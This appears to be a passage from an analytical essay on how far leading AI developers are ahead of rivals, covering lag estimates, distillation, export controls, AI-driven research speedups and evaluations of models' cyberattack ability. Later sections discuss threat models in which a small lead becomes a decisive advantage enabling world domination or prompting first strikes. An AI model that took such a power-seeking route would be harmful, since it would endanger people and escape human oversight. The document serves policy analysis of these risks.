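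Another objection is that an American slowdown would let China take the lead. Amodei partly shares this concern and wants stricter export controls on advanced chips alongside pacing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down and keep most of its lead, because Chinese developers learn much from American models. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese companies would also wait six more months to learn from it.

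Limits on computing power would shorten the lead more, but perhaps by less than people expect. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so by the same reasoning, halving American computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months.

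These estimates are rough and assume that China learns mostly from released models. If Chinese companies steal unreleased models or improve their own methods faster, a delay would reduce the American lead more. Better protection against copying widens the initial American lead, but Chinese progress would then slow less when American companies delay a release.

Other critics consider the proposals too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should be able to set stricter rules than the federal minimum, but calls the safety standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

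The length of Anthropic's delay supports the charge of weakness. It lasted six weeks, while Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double speed, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still make as much in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.

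## How far ahead the leading AI developers are

Anthropic could lose its place at the frontier because of its six-week delay only if a rival was less than six weeks behind. Outsiders cannot observe the gap between developers directly, so analysts estimate it from test scores and computing power. Most published estimates compare closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. These estimates also give a rough idea of the gap between the United States and China, because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

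### Three ways to measure a lead

The most common way to measure the lead is to compare the dates on which different models reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, but its lag has grown by a day every day since because a released model does not improve.

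Small differences in score can change these lags a great deal, because developers release models in steps. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single capabilities index, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9. GPT-5 had reached 150 in August 2025, 109 days before Anthropic released Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 had scored half a point higher, the lag would have been only six days, because the first model to reach that score was Gemini 3 Pro. The margin of error on Opus 4.5's score was about three points either way.

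Matching dates also gives only a backward-looking measure of the gap. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking gap matters more to a leader considering slowing down, but estimating it requires a forecast of the follower's speed.

Another method compares capability on a single date. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether models can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and the leading American models averaged 76 percent with their safeguards switched off. The American models gained full control of the target, the most severe kind of attack,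 on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. By Raschka's dates, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out, so a short lag can still mean a large difference in dangerous capabilities.

Computing power offers another way to estimate the lead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. In the estimate that ChinaTalk cited, a sixteenfold advantage gives a lead of about 13 months. By the same reasoning, a sevenfold advantage gives a lead of about nine months. Most measured lags are shorter than that, so Chinese developers may be partly compensating in other ways. American companies may also use more of their chips to serve customers rather than to develop models.

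The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train a model towards a public test, deliberately or not, which makes the model look closer to the frontier than it is in ordinary use. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz suspected this of Kimi K3 and guessed that it was really about six months behind.

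### The latest estimates

Some of the most careful comparisons are in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of hacking ability to estimate how far behind GLM-5.3 is, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives the American government's estimate for the same model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Mozilla promotes open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several more estimates.

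| Models and type of test | Source | Lag behind the closed or American frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general, December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, general, December 2026 | Raschka | 177 days |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity, October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity, September 2026 | NIST, in The Straits Times | About 4 months |
| Open-weight models, length of task, September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
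| Open-weight models, furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| Open-weight models, general, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Chinese models, general, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

For GLM-5.3, the two estimates differ by two or three months, so a change of that size between studies may reflect the method rather than the models. The gap in cybersecurity seems to have narrowed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. On general tests, Epoch AI's average gap was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, which is too small a change to call a trend.

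The leading American companies are much closer to one another. In Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, GPT-5.2 scored 152 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150, with overlapping margins of error. The order has changed repeatedly since then. In July 2026, Google's next flagship was months late because it had missed its performance targets, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. By late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its main index, and in early December Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that Raschka used. If the leading company changes within weeks, comparing releases that come months apart can't measure the lead.

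### What unreleased models hide

All these comparisons date a model from when the public, or at least outside testers, could first use it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Claude Mythos shows how much the choice of starting date can matter. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos, could build complete software attacks. It succeeded in 12 percent of attempts, against 14 percent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about six months after Anthropic began to hold Mythos back, four months after it announced the model and two months after it released a Mythos-class model for general use.

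Followers keep models private too, so the size of the error depends on the difference:

actual lead = lead between releases + leader's holding time − follower's holding time.

Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety tests, while Anthropic held its model back for about four months. Comparing only general release dates therefore understates Anthropic's lead in this case by about three and a half months.

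### How months turn into capability

The same lag means more when progress is fast. If capability doubles at a steady rate and both developers follow the same path, the leader's advantage is

2^(lag / doubling time).

| Lag | Capability doubles every 9 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.12 times | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | 1.26 times | 2 times | 8 times |
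| 6 months | 1.6 times | 4 times | 64 times |

To make its estimate, Mozilla applies this formula to data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a human. For closed models it doubles about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed model can do tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. When the best closed model can do a 12-hour task, the best open one can do a task of about seven hours.

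Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. On these numbers, open models would catch up in about 3 months if closed development stopped today, and in about 11 months if both continued at their current rates. The forward-looking gap can therefore be shorter or longer than the backward-looking one. The 11-month estimate is probably too optimistic for open models because, as in Gan's model, a follower that relies on copying slows down as less remains to copy.

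A model that can do tasks twice as long is also not necessarily twice as useful to a business or an army. Some tasks have thresholds, as the hacking test did, and a small gain near a threshold can matter more than a large one elsewhere.

### Why a small lead might become decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a lead decisive if it would let one project achieve complete world domination. Whether anyone gets such a lead depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days or weeks, a project a few months ahead will finish it before its rivals start. If it takes decades, several projects will probably be advancing at the same time.

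Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a transition lasting years could also produce a decisive lead. The importance of a lead depends on how much technology changes during it. If AI compressed decades of progress into a few years, a lead of several months could matter as much as a lead of several years does now.

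AI that does AI research could make each doubling of capability take less time than the one before, because better models speed up the research that produces still better models. If the doubling time fell from nine months to one, the leader's advantage over a follower that stayed exactly three months behind would rise from 1.26 times to 8 times, even though the follower had made no mistakes.

The lag in months can also grow if the leader has more computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the leader can use more copies of its best AI to do its own research. The gap in capability could then widen even if the ratio of computing power between companies stays the same.

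A large technical advantage does not automatically bring military or economic power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reviews fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. A country with either capability could attack without fearing nuclear retaliation. The paper also reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even against superintelligence.

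### What keeps rivals close

Developers that are behind can copy the leader's methods. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing the protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would need to train a new model, which might take three months. Copying can therefore stop a lag from growing without eliminating it. If capability doubled every month, a three-month lag would be large.

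Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can save a great deal of computing power. About 4 billion tokens, or pieces of text, were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to other models, and Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The transfer is incomplete, particularly to smaller models. On a hard science test, R1 scored 71.5 percent, while a distilled model with a similar number of active parameters scored 62.1 percent and a very small one scored 33.8 percent.

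Some of the companies that Epoch AI studied have about a tenth of the computing power of those at the frontier. Its analyst guesses that distillation makes that gap several times smaller but does not close it. Anthropic says Chinese developers are close behind because of distillation and loopholes in export rules. It has a commercial interest in that explanation, since its own models are being copied. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain Kimi K3's results. Dylan Patel of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis also credited a small, very talented team.

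Staff who change companies also take knowledge with them, but this helps leaders as well as followers. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The companies with the most computing power can therefore also attract the most talent.

Shared suppliers also limit a developer's lead. Five American companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, and several of them rent it out, so a better chip reaches several rivals at around the same time. The effect is weaker when the supplier is also a competitor, as Google is, or when export rules exclude a buyer.

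Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose each doubling of capability doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do in a given time. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long. If it needs three times as much, it takes 1.5 times as long. Starting from a doubling time of nine months, after five more doublings a three-month lead would make the leader 2.6 times as capable as its rival in the first case and 1.03 times as capable in the second. The argument for a decisive lead depends heavily on which case is closer to reality.

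Thinking faster doesn't speed up all of the work. Suppose a project spends a quarter of its time waiting for training runs, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast. The whole project then runs only about three times as fast, and it could never run more than four times as fast unless the waits got shorter. New weapons and factories also need materials, testing and buyers, and the time this takes gives rivals a chance to respond.

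### Evidence from AI that does AI research

Recent evidence weakens the argument about waiting for experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts. AI's efficiency by this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

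If the result held for all of a company's experiments, the company could learn as much as before with 43 percent of the computing power. Experiments use most of AI developers' computing power, so this would free up a lot of it. The result suggests faster progress, as does METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they were a year ago.

But eight tasks are a small sample of AI research. *TasteVal* does not measure how well AI decides which problems are worth studying, or whether findings from small experiments hold in a very large training run. It also measures a speed-up, not a developer's lead over others. Anthropic sells Opus 5.5, so other developers may benefit from it too. A leader gets an exclusive benefit only from models it keeps private.

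Growth in computing power suggests a more moderate pace. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* reports faster growth in the capacity to run AI agents, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which allows more AI researchers to work at once. Neither figure shows how the growth was divided among companies, which determines the size of a lead.

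So far, leads measured in months have not lengthened as AI has taken over more of the research, which counts against the idea that a leader is already pulling away. It is weaker evidence about the gap in capability, because if progress has doubled in speed, a three-month lag today represents as much progress as a six-month lag did before. Mowshowitz noted that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but that "the months are denser now".

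### How slowing down or export controls would change a lead

When progress is faster, a leader that pauses gives up more relative capability, although it can pause for just as long before a follower on the same path catches up. A delay of a month and a half reduces the leader's relative capability by a factor of 1.12 if capability doubles every nine months, and by a factor of 2.8 if it doubles every month. Bostrom expects a pause to improve safety most at a late stage, which is also when a leader would lose the most by pausing alone.

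A leading company loses less of its lead by slowing down if followers mostly copy, as ChinaTalk argues, but how much it loses depends on the type of delay. If it continues its research but withholds its models, followers get no new outputs to distill, and its lead may even grow. Stopping research gives followers time to catch up with what it has already published.

If both sides instead agree to halve their speed, the leader keeps the same advantage in capability, but a three-month lead becomes a six-month one. That would give the leader more time to react if the follower broke the agreement. As in Gan's model of a joint pause, the benefit shrinks if computing power keeps growing.

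Export controls slow the follower. They matter more if progress depends on computing power, and would matter even more if that power ran AI systems that do research. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power through 2025. By the conversion ChinaTalk cited, removing that third would add about two months to the American lead. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which Patel thinks makes part of the controls pointless.

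Chip controls are less effective if followers advance mainly by copying or by using their chips better. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in The Decoder said Moonshot built its own training software because it was short of chips. If research gets steadily harder, controls delay a follower but don't stop it from catching up, because the leader reaches the difficult problems first.

If a small lead could become decisive, controls would give the leader more time to pause but would also frighten its rival. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so a government that is behind may overestimate the gap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quicker to attack in a crisis. A leader that wants to use its extra time for safety would therefore need to convince its rival that it is not using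 that time to prepare for domination.
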